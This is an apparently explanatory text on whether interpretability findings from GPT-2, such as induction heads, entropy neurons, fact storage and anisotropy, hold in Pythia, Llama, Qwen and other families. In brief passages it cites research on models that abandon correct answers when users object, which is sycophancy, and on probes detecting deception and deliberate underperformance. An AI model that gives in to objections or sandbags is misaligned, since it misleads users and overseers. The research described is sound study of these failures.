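Models in one family share a design and a training recipe, so comparing sizes within a family doesn't show whether a finding holds when both change. Pythia, Llama and Qwen are decoder-only transformers like GPT-2, but their developers altered several parts of the network and trained it on different text. Some findings from GPT-2 recur in these families almost unchanged, while others hold only in part, including a well-known claim about where language models store facts.

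### Design differences

The table lists changes that could affect an attempt to repeat a GPT-2 experiment.

| Part of the network | GPT-2 | Common alternative | Possible effect on a probe's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A learned vector in the first activation | Rotary positions (Pythia, Llama, Qwen) | A probe for a token's position may fail in the earliest layers. |
| Order of blocks | Attention, then feed-forward | Both in parallel (GPT-J, Pythia) | Some information may appear a layer later. |
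| Attention heads | Separate K and V for each head | Grouped-query attention (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Mistral 7B) | Removing one shared part disables several heads. |
| Feed-forward block | g(xA)B | Gated block (Llama, Qwen, Mistral) | Probes of single neurons may not measure comparable units. |
| Output matrix | Same as the input matrix | Separate matrix (Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B) | A lens may give less readable word lists. |
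| Feed-forward blocks per layer | One | Mixture of experts (Mixtral, some Qwen3 models) | A probe of one expert covers only the tokens that reach it. |

With rotary positions, the model adds no position vector at the start. Each head instead rotates the vectors that it compares, by angles that depend on their positions:

score(i, j) = (xᵢQRᵢ) · (xⱼKRⱼ) / √d

Here Rᵢ is the rotation for position i, and d is the number of entries in each vector. Rotating both vectors by the same angles leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between i and j.

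In a parallel layer, the attention and feed-forward blocks read the same vector x, and the layer returns x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x). Suppose a head in layer 6 copies the information that "painters" is plural to the position of "bridge". In GPT-2, the feed-forward block of layer 6 can use this information, but in Pythia, which has parallel layers, the first feed-forward block that can use it is in layer 7.

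Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several heads use the same K and V. According to *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), when H heads share G sets of K and V, head h uses set ⌊h / r⌋, where r = H / G. Heads and sets are numbered from 0, and the brackets mean rounding down. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads and four sets in each layer, so each set is shared by seven heads.

A gated feed-forward block has a third matrix, C, and computes (g(xA) ∘ xC)B, where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each neuron's activation is therefore the product of two numbers computed from x. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them.

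Developers rarely make these changes one at a time. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of why models miscount, used Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia-410M. The two larger models have 32 heads that share eight sets of K and V. In Pythia-410M, each head has its own K and V, but the model is also about a twentieth of the others' size and was trained on different text. If a probe worked on Qwen and Mistral but failed on Pythia, we couldn't tell from these three models which difference was responsible.

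### Induction heads

Induction heads are probably the best example of a finding that holds across families. They continue repeated text. If "Jane Marple" appears early in a document and "Jane" comes up again, an induction head makes "Marple" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how two heads in different layers do this:

1. At "Marple", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and records in the residual stream that "Jane" came before.
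2. At the second "Jane", the induction head looks for a position with this record and finds "Marple".
3. The induction head copies "Marple" to the output, which raises its score.

The mechanism needs at least two layers, because the induction head relies on the output of a head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in small models with two layers but not in models with one, so even this finding doesn't strictly hold for all transformers.

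To look for induction heads in larger models, the team defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and raise the score of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the model can't predict the repeat from common phrases. The team analysed 34 transformers over the course of training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed early, during a short period in which the models also became much better at using earlier text. The team measured this improvement by subtracting the average prediction error at the 50th token from the average error at the 500th.

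Other researchers have found induction heads in several families. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes two kinds in Llama 2 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. One kind copies the next token, and the other copies larger units of meaning, such as a word made of several tokens.

The number of induction heads in each family is harder to compare. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts seven among the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but a head qualified just by ranking in the top 5% on both parts of the definition. Every model has heads in its top 5%, and if the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would be in the top 5% on both by chance, so the heads' actual scores are better evidence than the count.

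A failure to replicate can also be misleading. Venkatesh reports no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, because removing up to 20 heads did not meaningfully hurt its performance on repeated random sequences. But the model already did much worse than random guessing on these sequences, so there was no performance to lose. Its best head still placed about 67% of its attention on the right token. The result therefore looks more like a problem with the test than evidence that the model lacks induction heads.

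Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They rated their evidence for this as strong and causal in small models without feed-forward blocks, but only medium and correlational in large models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies GPT-2, Pythia and other models. It finds that induction heads are distinct from function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task demonstrated in the prompt, although heads' induction and function vector scores correlate. The finding that induction heads exist therefore generalises much better than the claim about what they contribute.

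### Entropy neurons

Earlier research on GPT-2 found a few neurons in the last layer with large output weights but almost no direct effect on the scores of individual words. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed that these "entropy neurons" make the model more or less confident without much changing the word it ranks highest.

The effect depends on the final LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. Let x be the residual stream without the neuron's contribution, v the contribution, and s the standard deviation. Leaving out the mean and the learned constants, the word scores are

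(x + v)U / s(x + v)

The output matrix U maps an entropy neuron's output v almost to zero, so the scores are roughly xU / s(x + v). A larger v increases the divisor, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor. Their order stays the same, but the softmax gives a flatter distribution, so the model's prediction is less certain. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions affect the scores little enough for a neuron to use them this way.

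To test the explanation, the team fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in prediction error. They then repeated the test with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, as expected if these neurons work through the divisor.

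Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Pythia and Llama 2 have separate input and output matrices, so entropy neurons don't depend on GPT-2's shared matrix. Gemma and Llama 2 also use gated feed-forward blocks and a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. But all the models rescale the residual stream just before the output matrix, which is a reason to expect entropy neurons in other models with this step and not in transformers without it.

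The finding concerns a type of neuron, whose index within the layer and count can differ between models. The mechanism is also easy to miss in any family. Someone who multiplied an entropy neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix U to see which words it promotes would find almost nothing, and might conclude that the neuron has no effect.

### Comparing numbers

Circuits for comparing two numbers vary much more between families. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* studied models much larger than GPT-2 small and found that the relevant information appears in later layers in Qwen than in other families. A probe trained only on an early layer to detect which number is larger might therefore succeed in the other families and fail in Qwen, although all the models can do the task.

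Models from different families can also differ at GPT-2 small's size. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, looked for circuits by calculating how small changes to each weight would affect the model's error on a task. They averaged the results over paraphrases of each prompt and kept the directions of change that recurred across prompts. For number comparison, they identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small, and five heads and a feed-forward component in Pythia-160M. Both models have 12 layers of 12 heads, so the number of available heads can't explain the difference. But He and colleagues found that the number of heads needed for the names task ranged from one to five across training runs of Pythia-160M. With one checkpoint per family, we can't tell whether a difference of this size comes from the family or the random seed.

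Researchers have made a similar observation about the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has 125 million parameters. It seems to solve the names task by a different route from GPT-2 small, and its later layers appear to do little. This observation comes from informal online discussion, not a measured comparison of circuits, so it is better treated as a reason to study GPT-Neo than as a finding about it. GPT-Neo's backup heads are also puzzling, because the model was trained without dropout. The same discussion offers another explanation for them, which is that they may have other main functions and take over the names task only incidentally.

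The way models represent numbers may generalise better than the circuits that compare them. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that activations in Llama and Mistral models space numbers roughly logarithmically, so that 10 is about as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. When the study repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B, a logarithmic scale again fitted better than a linear one at all 14 of the main layers tested. But it accounted for at most 54% of the variation in distances at these layers, compared with peaks of 83% to 88% in the Llama and Mistral models.

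Other representations vary more between model families. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) studies models that give up an answer when the user objects, and identifies a direction in the activations for each of four types of objection. The least similar pair of directions had a cosine of 0.67 to 0.87 in five Qwen models, but only 0.25 to 0.51 in three Llama models. A probe trained on one type of objection might therefore detect the others in Qwen but miss some in Llama. The three Llama models derive from a common parent, so they are not independent tests of their family.

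### Where models keep facts

In 2022 Meng and colleagues traced factual recall in GPT models to early and middle feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject. When GPT-2 completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", for example, that token is "France". Researchers have since used this result to decide which weights to change when editing a fact.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the analysis on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The main method, causal tracing, has three steps:

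1. Run the model on a sentence that it completes correctly, and store its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise in the subject's input vectors, which usually makes the right answer less likely.
3. Keep the noise but restore one activation to its stored value, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

A large rise suggests that the restored component carries information about the fact. In GPT and Llama models, the largest rises came mostly from early feed-forward blocks. In Qwen models, early attention blocks also had a large effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen relies more on attention for factual recall.

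A second test gave a conflicting result. The team again restored an activation, but this time kept the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at its corrupted value. If the layer matters, this should remove much of the benefit of restoring the activation. They chose the layers where the effect was most concentrated.

| Model | Benefit lost through the attention layer | Benefit lost through the feed-forward layer |
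|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, feed-forward blocks matter most in every model, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention's importance, because information can take another path when one attention layer is blocked. They therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and measured what share of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were similar in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early attention substantially reduced this share in Qwen. However, this second test measures whether the model produces words related to the subject, which is less specific than recalling the right fact.

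Some models also differed from others in their family. Early attention contributed substantially in GPT-2 large, as it did in Qwen, and blocking it in Llama 3.2 3B caused a clear drop. Comparing only GPT-2 large with Qwen might therefore have shown no difference between the families. The DeepSeek models add less independent evidence than a separate family would, because their developers started from Qwen or Llama models, and the results mostly resembled those of the parent model.

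Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also applied causal tracing to Qwen, using Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. They expressed each rise as a share of the probability lost through the noise:

100 × (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

Two studies together suggest that the GPT-2 finding partly carries over to other model families. In one, early feed-forward blocks were again the main site, and early attention made a secondary contribution. Feed-forward blocks near the end of the subject are also important in Qwen, but early attention seems to play a larger part than in most GPT and Llama models.

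None of the design differences that Choe and colleagues examined explains this by itself. For example, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 both use grouped-query attention, yet Llama's results are closer to GPT-2's than Qwen's are. The number of heads, feed-forward width and vocabulary size don't explain the difference either. They also tested whether Qwen's pattern came from subjects that take up several tokens, but it remained when every subject was a single token.

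Venkatesh gives grouped-query attention a much larger role. He compared Pythia with Qwen 2.5 on three tasks by counting how many attention heads he had to remove before a model lost 80% of its performance. For facts that all the models in a family knew, Pythia needed 50 to 135 removals and Qwen needed one. For the names task, Pythia needed two to five and Qwen again needed one. He concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does.

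The comparison has several problems. Removing a shared set of K and V in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six of the layer's 12 heads at once, so one removal there isn't equivalent to one in Pythia. Qwen also received the facts as questions, while Pythia received them as sentences to complete. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both facts and names was in the first layer, which suggests that removing it may damage text processing in general. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and vocabulary, and that separating these causes would require models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention.

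In mixture-of-experts models, a fact may depend on a few experts instead of a whole feed-forward block. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) found that restoring one expert in layer 44 of a Qwen3 model helped more than restoring comparable experts. In Mixtral, the expert selected in the same way did worse than its controls, and only the full set of experts chosen by the router accounted for the effect. Feed-forward blocks may therefore recall facts in both models, but the claim that a single expert does so holds only in the Qwen3 model.

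### One method on six families

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (July 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, a software library that can run the same circuit search on many models, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tested it on six model families with two tasks from earlier GPT-2 research: picking the right name and completing a range of years.

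The search compares pairs of prompts that call for different answers. For a component whose output is a on one prompt and a′ on the other, it estimates the importance of a connection as

(a − a′) · average gradient

where the gradient measures how much a small change at the receiving end of the connection would affect the answer. The team then scored each circuit in two ways. The patching score measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit recovers when activations from the contrasting prompt replace others. The removal score measures how much remains when everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

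| Model | Names: patching | Names: removal | Years: patching | Years: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

The patching scores are almost identical across the six families, while the removal scores for the names task range from 0.244 to 1.000. Seth and colleagues attribute this spread to the removal test itself, because its results depend heavily on what replaces the missing activations. The scores are therefore not good evidence that Phi-2 has a cleaner circuit than Gemma.

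The high patching scores are also less impressive because the circuits are very large. For the names task in Llama 3.2 1B, the circuit contained 371 of 528 components, or about 70%. In Gemma, the circuit did only 1.2 times as well as a random selection of the same size, although the advantage was larger in the other families. Circuits found with different samples of prompts shared 80% to 92% of their combined components, but two random selections of 70% would share about 54% by chance.

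The study didn't compare what the components do in different families. In another of its experiments, on the names task in GPT-2 small, a different search method found a circuit with a patching score of 0.894 and a removal score of 1.000. Of this circuit's 15 highest-ranked components, 12 were feed-forward blocks and none was among the 15 heads that earlier researchers had identified. If two circuits in the same model can score well with such different leading components, similar scores in two families are weak evidence that both use the same mechanism.

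The experiment shows that a method developed largely on GPT-2 can find useful components in models with rotary position embeddings, gated blocks and grouped-query attention. This makes it much easier to compare families, but researchers still have to examine the circuits and test whether their parts play the same roles in each family.

### Encoders and Mamba

Some researchers extend their conclusions to transformers as a class. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures how much the contributions to a model's prediction cancel one another out. It finds the same pattern in twelve models from seven families, from GPT-2 small to models with 7 billion parameters, and treats this as evidence for "a property of transformers more generally". Twelve models are much better evidence than one, but transformers also include encoders, which read text in both directions. Even if all transformers share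 the property, other architectures may have it too.

Park and Jo's study comes close to testing encoders. It compared Llama and Qwen with two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Like BERT, the diffusion models can use the whole text at every position and learn by filling in hidden tokens. To write an answer, they start with a row of masks and replace them a few at a time. Dream started from Qwen's weights, so it may have inherited its similarities to Qwen. LLaDA is more informative because its developers trained it from scratch.

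In both masked models, causal tracing pointed to early feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject, as it had in the ordinary language models. This is a little surprising because, in GPT-2, the last token of "Eiffel Tower" is the first position at which the model can combine the whole name, whereas LLaDA can do so at any position. The effect in the masked models was weaker and more diffuse, even when Park and Jo compared predictions of similar confidence.

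Although the information was in the same location in both kinds of model, editing didn't always work equally well. Changing a fact worked comparably when the new answer was a single token, but with longer answers, performance fell much more sharply in the masked models. The editing method accounted only for a fully masked answer, whereas these models generate a longer answer in stages, with some of its tokens visible and others still masked. Including these stages in the method restored much of the performance. A finding about where information is located can therefore carry over even if an intervention based on it needs to change.

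LLaDA and Dream are much larger than BERT and generate text, so they are only partial substitutes for classic encoders. A direct test of the plural-subject probe on BERT would have to hide the verb and everything after it, so that BERT couldn't get the subject's number from "were".

Mamba predicts the next token from earlier text, as GPT-2 does, but it isn't a transformer and has no attention heads. It keeps a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that the two architectures can still have similar mechanisms. Researchers who used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with a transformer found that most features were similar. Mamba also had a circuit for continuing repeated text whose structure resembled that of induction heads. However, Mamba wrote information about a token into its state one position later, a delay that the transformer didn't show.

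Induction therefore can't depend entirely on attention. It is probably so common because it helps predict the next token. Models may represent grammatical number for the same reason, since Mamba also has to predict whether "was" or "were" comes next. If a probe for plural subjects worked equally well on Mamba, presenting the result as a discovery about transformers would be misleading, even if it held for many of them. Entropy neurons depend more on a model's design, but the parts they depend on are the final normalisation and the output matrix, and a model without attention can have both.

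## Is the geometry of GPT-2's representations common to all transformers?

A 2019 study found that GPT-2's activation vectors mostly point in similar directions, and many researchers came to assume this was true of every transformer. In 2024, two researchers reported counterexamples from the Pythia family of models.

### Vectors in a narrow cone

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v, it is

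cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Researchers average it over many pairs of randomly chosen tokens. If the vectors point equally in all directions, the average is close to 0 and the vectors are isotropic. If they crowd into a narrow cone, the average is closer to 1 and they are anisotropic.

The vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles to each other, so their average cosine is 0. If each vector is given a fourth entry of 3, so that the first becomes (1, 0, 0, 3), the dot product of any two is 9 and each has length √10, so the average cosine rises to 9/10. The vectors are exactly as far apart as before, but they now share a large component.

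The average cosine is mainly a measure of this shared component. If û is a vector scaled to length 1, the average over all pairs of n vectors is

(‖Σ û‖² − n) / (n² − n)

For large n, this is very nearly the squared length of the average û. It reveals little about how the vectors are spread in other directions.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, calculated the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in every layer of GPT-2 small, BERT and ELMo. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose steeply, until almost any two words in the last layer had a cosine similarity close to 1. BERT and ELMo were also anisotropic in every layer after the input, and generally more so in higher layers. Ethayarajh suggested that high anisotropy is inherent to contextualisation, the process of adjusting a word's vector to its context, or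 is at least a by-product of it. Only two of the three models tested, GPT-2 and BERT, are transformers.

In the same year, Gao and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect anisotropy in the output matrix. Each training step moves the output vectors of all the wrong words away from the current activation. A rare word is almost always one of the wrong words, so training tends to push rare words in the same direction. According to Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, researchers often took anisotropy for granted in any transformer because they had a theory, several consistent findings and no known exception. Machina and Mercer also point out a gap in the theory. The pushes from different activations can cancel out if the activations are spread evenly.

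### Three dimensions out of 768

Part of the original finding came from the measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into a contribution from each dimension i:

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

These contributions add up to the cosine. In the small example above, the fourth entry contributes all of the 0.9. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged the contributions over 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four transformers with 768 dimensions (GPT-2 small, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). They found that a few outlier dimensions, which they call rogue dimensions, contributed most of the similarity.

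The table's last column shows how much of the variation in cosine similarity between pairs can still be explained after the three largest contributors are removed.

| GPT-2 small | Average cosine | Share from the top three dimensions | Variation explained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.485 | 74% | 68% |
| Layer 11 | 0.640 | 81% | 35% |
| Layer 12 | 0.885 | 97% | 23% |

In the last layer, cosine similarity mostly compares three numbers. Without the top five dimensions, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of all four models.

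The outlier dimensions matter much less to the model's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in GPT-2's last layer, its predictions hardly changed. Outlier dimensions in these models often respond strongly to full stops or the first token of a text. This may be why leaving out early positions helped so much when a forum user fitted the Jacobian lens to GPT-2.

A simple remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosine similarities then agreed better with human ratings of how similar two words are, in all but BERT's early layers. After standardisation, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones, although earlier researchers had concluded from raw similarities that the last layers lose much of their information about word similarity.

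Timkey and van Schijndel call anisotropy an artefact of the measure, which is a slight overstatement. GPT-2's vectors do share a direction, but we can infer little from this about the other 765 dimensions. The number of outlier dimensions also depends on the coordinates, because rotating the space would spread their contribution over many dimensions without changing any cosine similarity.

A shared component is no obstacle to a linear probe. If every activation h has the same vector m added to it, then

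w · (h + m) + b = w · h + (w · m + b)

so only the constant needs to change. A probe for plural subjects could work equally well in a model with an average cosine of 0.9 and in one with an average of 0.

### Attention as a possible cause

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested whether rare words caused anisotropy. They first measured models that take characters or bytes as input instead of words, such as CANINE and ByT5. All had substantial anisotropy in at least one layer, and those that used only characters or bytes seemed to have more than the others. They then measured models that take speech or images as input instead of text. Three speech models, including OpenAI's Whisper, had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image transformers were also anisotropic, while most of the convolutional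 image networks were not.

This is good evidence that rare words are not the only cause, and the contrast with convolutional networks is some evidence that attention contributes. But two image transformers were exceptions. MiT had roughly isotropic activations, and ViT had a low average cosine in all its layers.

Godey and colleagues looked for a cause inside the transformer itself by passing random input vectors through an untrained BERT-style block. The output vectors had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs. When the team added the same vector to every input and lengthened that vector, attention became sharper, meaning that each token concentrated its attention on fewer tokens. They also followed one BERT training run, in which the average query (xQ) and average key (xK) drifted along parallel lines, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions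 in the last ones, while attention became sharper.

Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours sharp attention and that this makes the vectors drift. The link is less direct than it looks. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a deviation qᵢ, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a deviation kⱼ. Apart from scaling, the attention score is

(q̄ + qᵢ) · (k̄ + kⱼ) = (q̄ + qᵢ) · k̄ + q̄ · kⱼ + qᵢ · kⱼ

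The first term on the right is the same for every position j, so the softmax cancels it. A component shared by all keys therefore can't sharpen attention, however large it makes the scores. The component shared by all queries can sharpen attention through q̄ · kⱼ, but it favours the same tokens for every query. If drift and sharpness increase together in a single training run, we can't tell from that run which one causes the other.

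### The Pythia counterexample

Three months later, Machina and Mercer published a paper whose title says almost the opposite. Their main score measures the output matrix U instead of the activations. Let uᵢ be the output vector for vocabulary item i, and let c be a vector of length 1. They calculated

Z(c) = Σᵢ exp(c · uᵢ)

I(U) = smallest Z(c) / largest Z(c)

with c running over the matrix's principal directions. If many output vectors point along one of these directions, Z is large there and the score falls towards 0. If the vectors are spread evenly, Z is about the same in every direction and the score is close to 1.

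The highest score in earlier research was 0.52, but the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters scored between 0.73 and 0.82. These are ordinary decoder-only transformers trained to predict the next token, so not all such models have strongly anisotropic output matrices.

One weakness of the score is that it depends on the vectors' length as well as their direction. Shrinking every output vector by the same factor leaves the cosines unchanged but brings every exponential closer to 1, which raises the score. However, Machina and Mercer also calculated the average cosine of the activations, using text from Pythia's training data. In the final layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model it was only 0.14, so the counterexample doesn't depend on the score alone.

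In the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, however, the average cosine was high through the middle layers and dropped sharply in the last layer. Godey and colleagues counted character models as anisotropic if at least one layer was substantially anisotropic, and by that standard these two models would count as anisotropic. The two papers' findings are therefore much more compatible than their titles, because Godey and colleagues looked for anisotropy anywhere in the network, while the other team based its main result on the output end.

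The final LayerNorm may help explain the drop. Its learned shift adds the same vector to every activation, like the fourth entry in the small example. This shift was small compared with the learned scale in the isotropic Pythia models, but not in the two smallest models.

Those two models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, had the least isotropic output matrices of all the models compared. A researcher who chose Pythia-160M because it is close in size to GPT-2 small would have found another anisotropic transformer and missed the exception. The 70-million-parameter model's output matrix became more isotropic for about the first third of training, then steadily less so until it was almost completely anisotropic.

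### Shared and separate matrices

Machina and Mercer suspected that the large Pythia models are isotropic because they have separate input and output matrices. GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, which supplied much of the earlier evidence, each use one matrix for both. But the two smallest Pythia models also have separate matrices, and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose design and data are very similar to Pythia's, was clearly less isotropic than the large Pythia models. Machina and Mercer acknowledge both problems, mention a later model with separate matrices that scored poorly on isotropy, and call for a controlled experiment.

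Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained small models that differed only in whether they used the same matrix for input and output, and measured the output matrix. The model sizes exclude the input and output matrices.

| Parameters | Average cosine, shared | Average cosine, separate | Isotropy score, shared | Isotropy score, separate |
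|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 28 million | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 75 million | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

At every size, the shared matrix was slightly more isotropic on both measures, the opposite of what Machina and Mercer suspected. The largest of these models is much smaller than Pythia-410M, so the effect could reverse at larger sizes.

The trend in the table also depends on the measure. As the models grow, the average cosine falls, which suggests that they become more isotropic, but the isotropy score also falls, which suggests that they become less so. Larger training batches lowered the average cosine, and stronger weight decay lowered it and raised the isotropy score. Weight decay keeps weights small, so some of the score's rise may be due to its dependence on length.

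Input matrices show a different pattern, with models falling into two groups. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) compared the input vectors of all the vocabulary items in dozens of open models. For each model, he took the mean cosine plus two standard deviations as a rough limit on the similarity of unrelated words. This limit was above 0.2 in one group and below 0.1 in the other. Nearly all the models in the first group use the same matrix for input and output, but there are exceptions in both directions, and Guha leaves the cause open. Gemma 2 models fall into both groups, with limits of 0.35 for the 2-billion-parameter version, 0.40 for the 9-billion version and 0.09 for the 27-billion version.

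These results seem to conflict, since sharing goes with less isotropy in one study and more in the other. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) suggests how both could be right. It finds that a shared matrix resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. The paper fits linear maps from the separate input and output matrices of one model to the shared matrix of a similar model. For two versions of OLMo-1B, the average cosine between matching words was 0.72 for the output matrix and 0.53 for the input matrix. For Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, it was 0.64 and 0.51.

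In Pythia, the input matrices are nearly isotropic at every size and the output matrices less so. If other models follow this pattern, a shared matrix will be less isotropic than a separate input matrix, as in Guha's comparison, even if it is slightly more isotropic than a separate output matrix, as Kulkarni and colleagues found. The geometry of GPT-2's input vectors may therefore largely reflect their second use, which is predicting words.

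### Anisotropy during training

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, studied the training updates of ten language models, both encoders and decoders, to find the origin of anisotropy. They identified the directions in which activations varied most early in training, then measured how much of the gradient, which determines the weight updates, lay along them. Early in training, these directions often had at least ten times as much gradient energy per dimension as other directions. This difference was usually smaller late in training, and it was smaller in the EuroBERT encoders than in the decoders. They conclude that anisotropy mostly arises early, when the updates keep reinforcing a few dominant directions.

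Part of this result follows from the way gradients work. For a weight matrix, the gradient they measured is

B = Σⱼ δⱼ(xⱼ − μ)ᵀ

where xⱼ is an activation, μ is the average activation and δⱼ is the error signal at the layer's output. Directions in which the activations vary a lot make (xⱼ − μ) large, so they will usually receive more of the gradient in any network. The comparison directions were equal in number but not in how much the activations varied along them.

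Three of the ten models were from the Pythia family, including the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions, whose output matrices Machina and Mercer had found to be isotropic. These models' gradients showed the same early concentration, so that concentration can't be enough to make a model's output matrix anisotropic. Bernas and colleagues don't discuss the conflict. Two years after Machina and Mercer's counterexample, their abstract still refers to "an inherent anisotropy phenomenon", and their paper cites Godey and colleagues but not Machina and Mercer.

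### Several answers for one model

Anisotropy can differ between parts of the same transformer. In Pythia-6.9B, the input matrix is nearly isotropic, the middle layers have a high average cosine, the final activations have an average cosine of 0.14, and the output matrix scores about 0.77. A general claim about anisotropy therefore has to specify which part it concerns and how anisotropy is measured. Kulkarni and colleagues likewise warn against treating the output matrix and the final activations as interchangeable.

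The early agreement between GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa was weaker evidence than it seemed. All three are transformers, but each also uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so their agreement couldn't show which of the two features mattered, if either did. Researchers nevertheless treated anisotropy as a law of transformers. The controlled experiment now suggests that sharing the matrix isn't the cause in small models, which leaves the isotropy of the large Pythia models without a good explanation. More models like the first three would have made the law look better supported without testing it. The Pythia family provided a useful test because it differed from them in several ways, though only its larger models were exceptions.

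## Which further models and checks would justify a general claim?

Research on anisotropy shows that a researcher who wants to extend a result from GPT-2 small has to choose further models carefully. The choice depends on how broad the claim is. Before adding any models, the researcher should check the result thoroughly in GPT-2 small itself.

### Fix the probe before adding models

A flaw in the labels or sentences usually produces the same misleading score in every model. Probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to the choice of model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts worked poorly on long ones. Probe quality also varied with the random starting weights, especially for non-linear probes. Someone who compared one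 probe from each of two models could mistake either effect for a difference between the models.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios to detect deception in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then tested it on other kinds of deception. The probe scored 0.606 on examples of deliberate underperformance, where guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on examples of that kind scored 0.869, so the activations contained the information, but the first probe relied on a direction that didn't generalise to these examples. A researcher who saw the low score in a new model instead of a new dataset could easily and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent deception.

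For the plural-subject probe, a sensible order of work is:

1. Confirm that GPT-2 small prefers "were" after plural subjects and "was" after singular ones.
2. Test the probe on unseen nouns, and on sentences in which both nouns are singular or both are plural.
3. Compare it with probes trained on coin-flip labels and on random weights.
4. Look for the same information with a second method, such as the difference between the average activations for plural and singular subjects.
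5. Reflect the activations and see whether the preferred verb changes.
6. Repeat all this in other models.

The early steps take little work, and failing them makes the later ones hard to interpret. For example, if the probe detects the number of the nearest noun, reflecting the activations might still change the verb, but we would learn little about the subject. If only the second method fails, the researcher can keep the claim but has to name the method that supports it.

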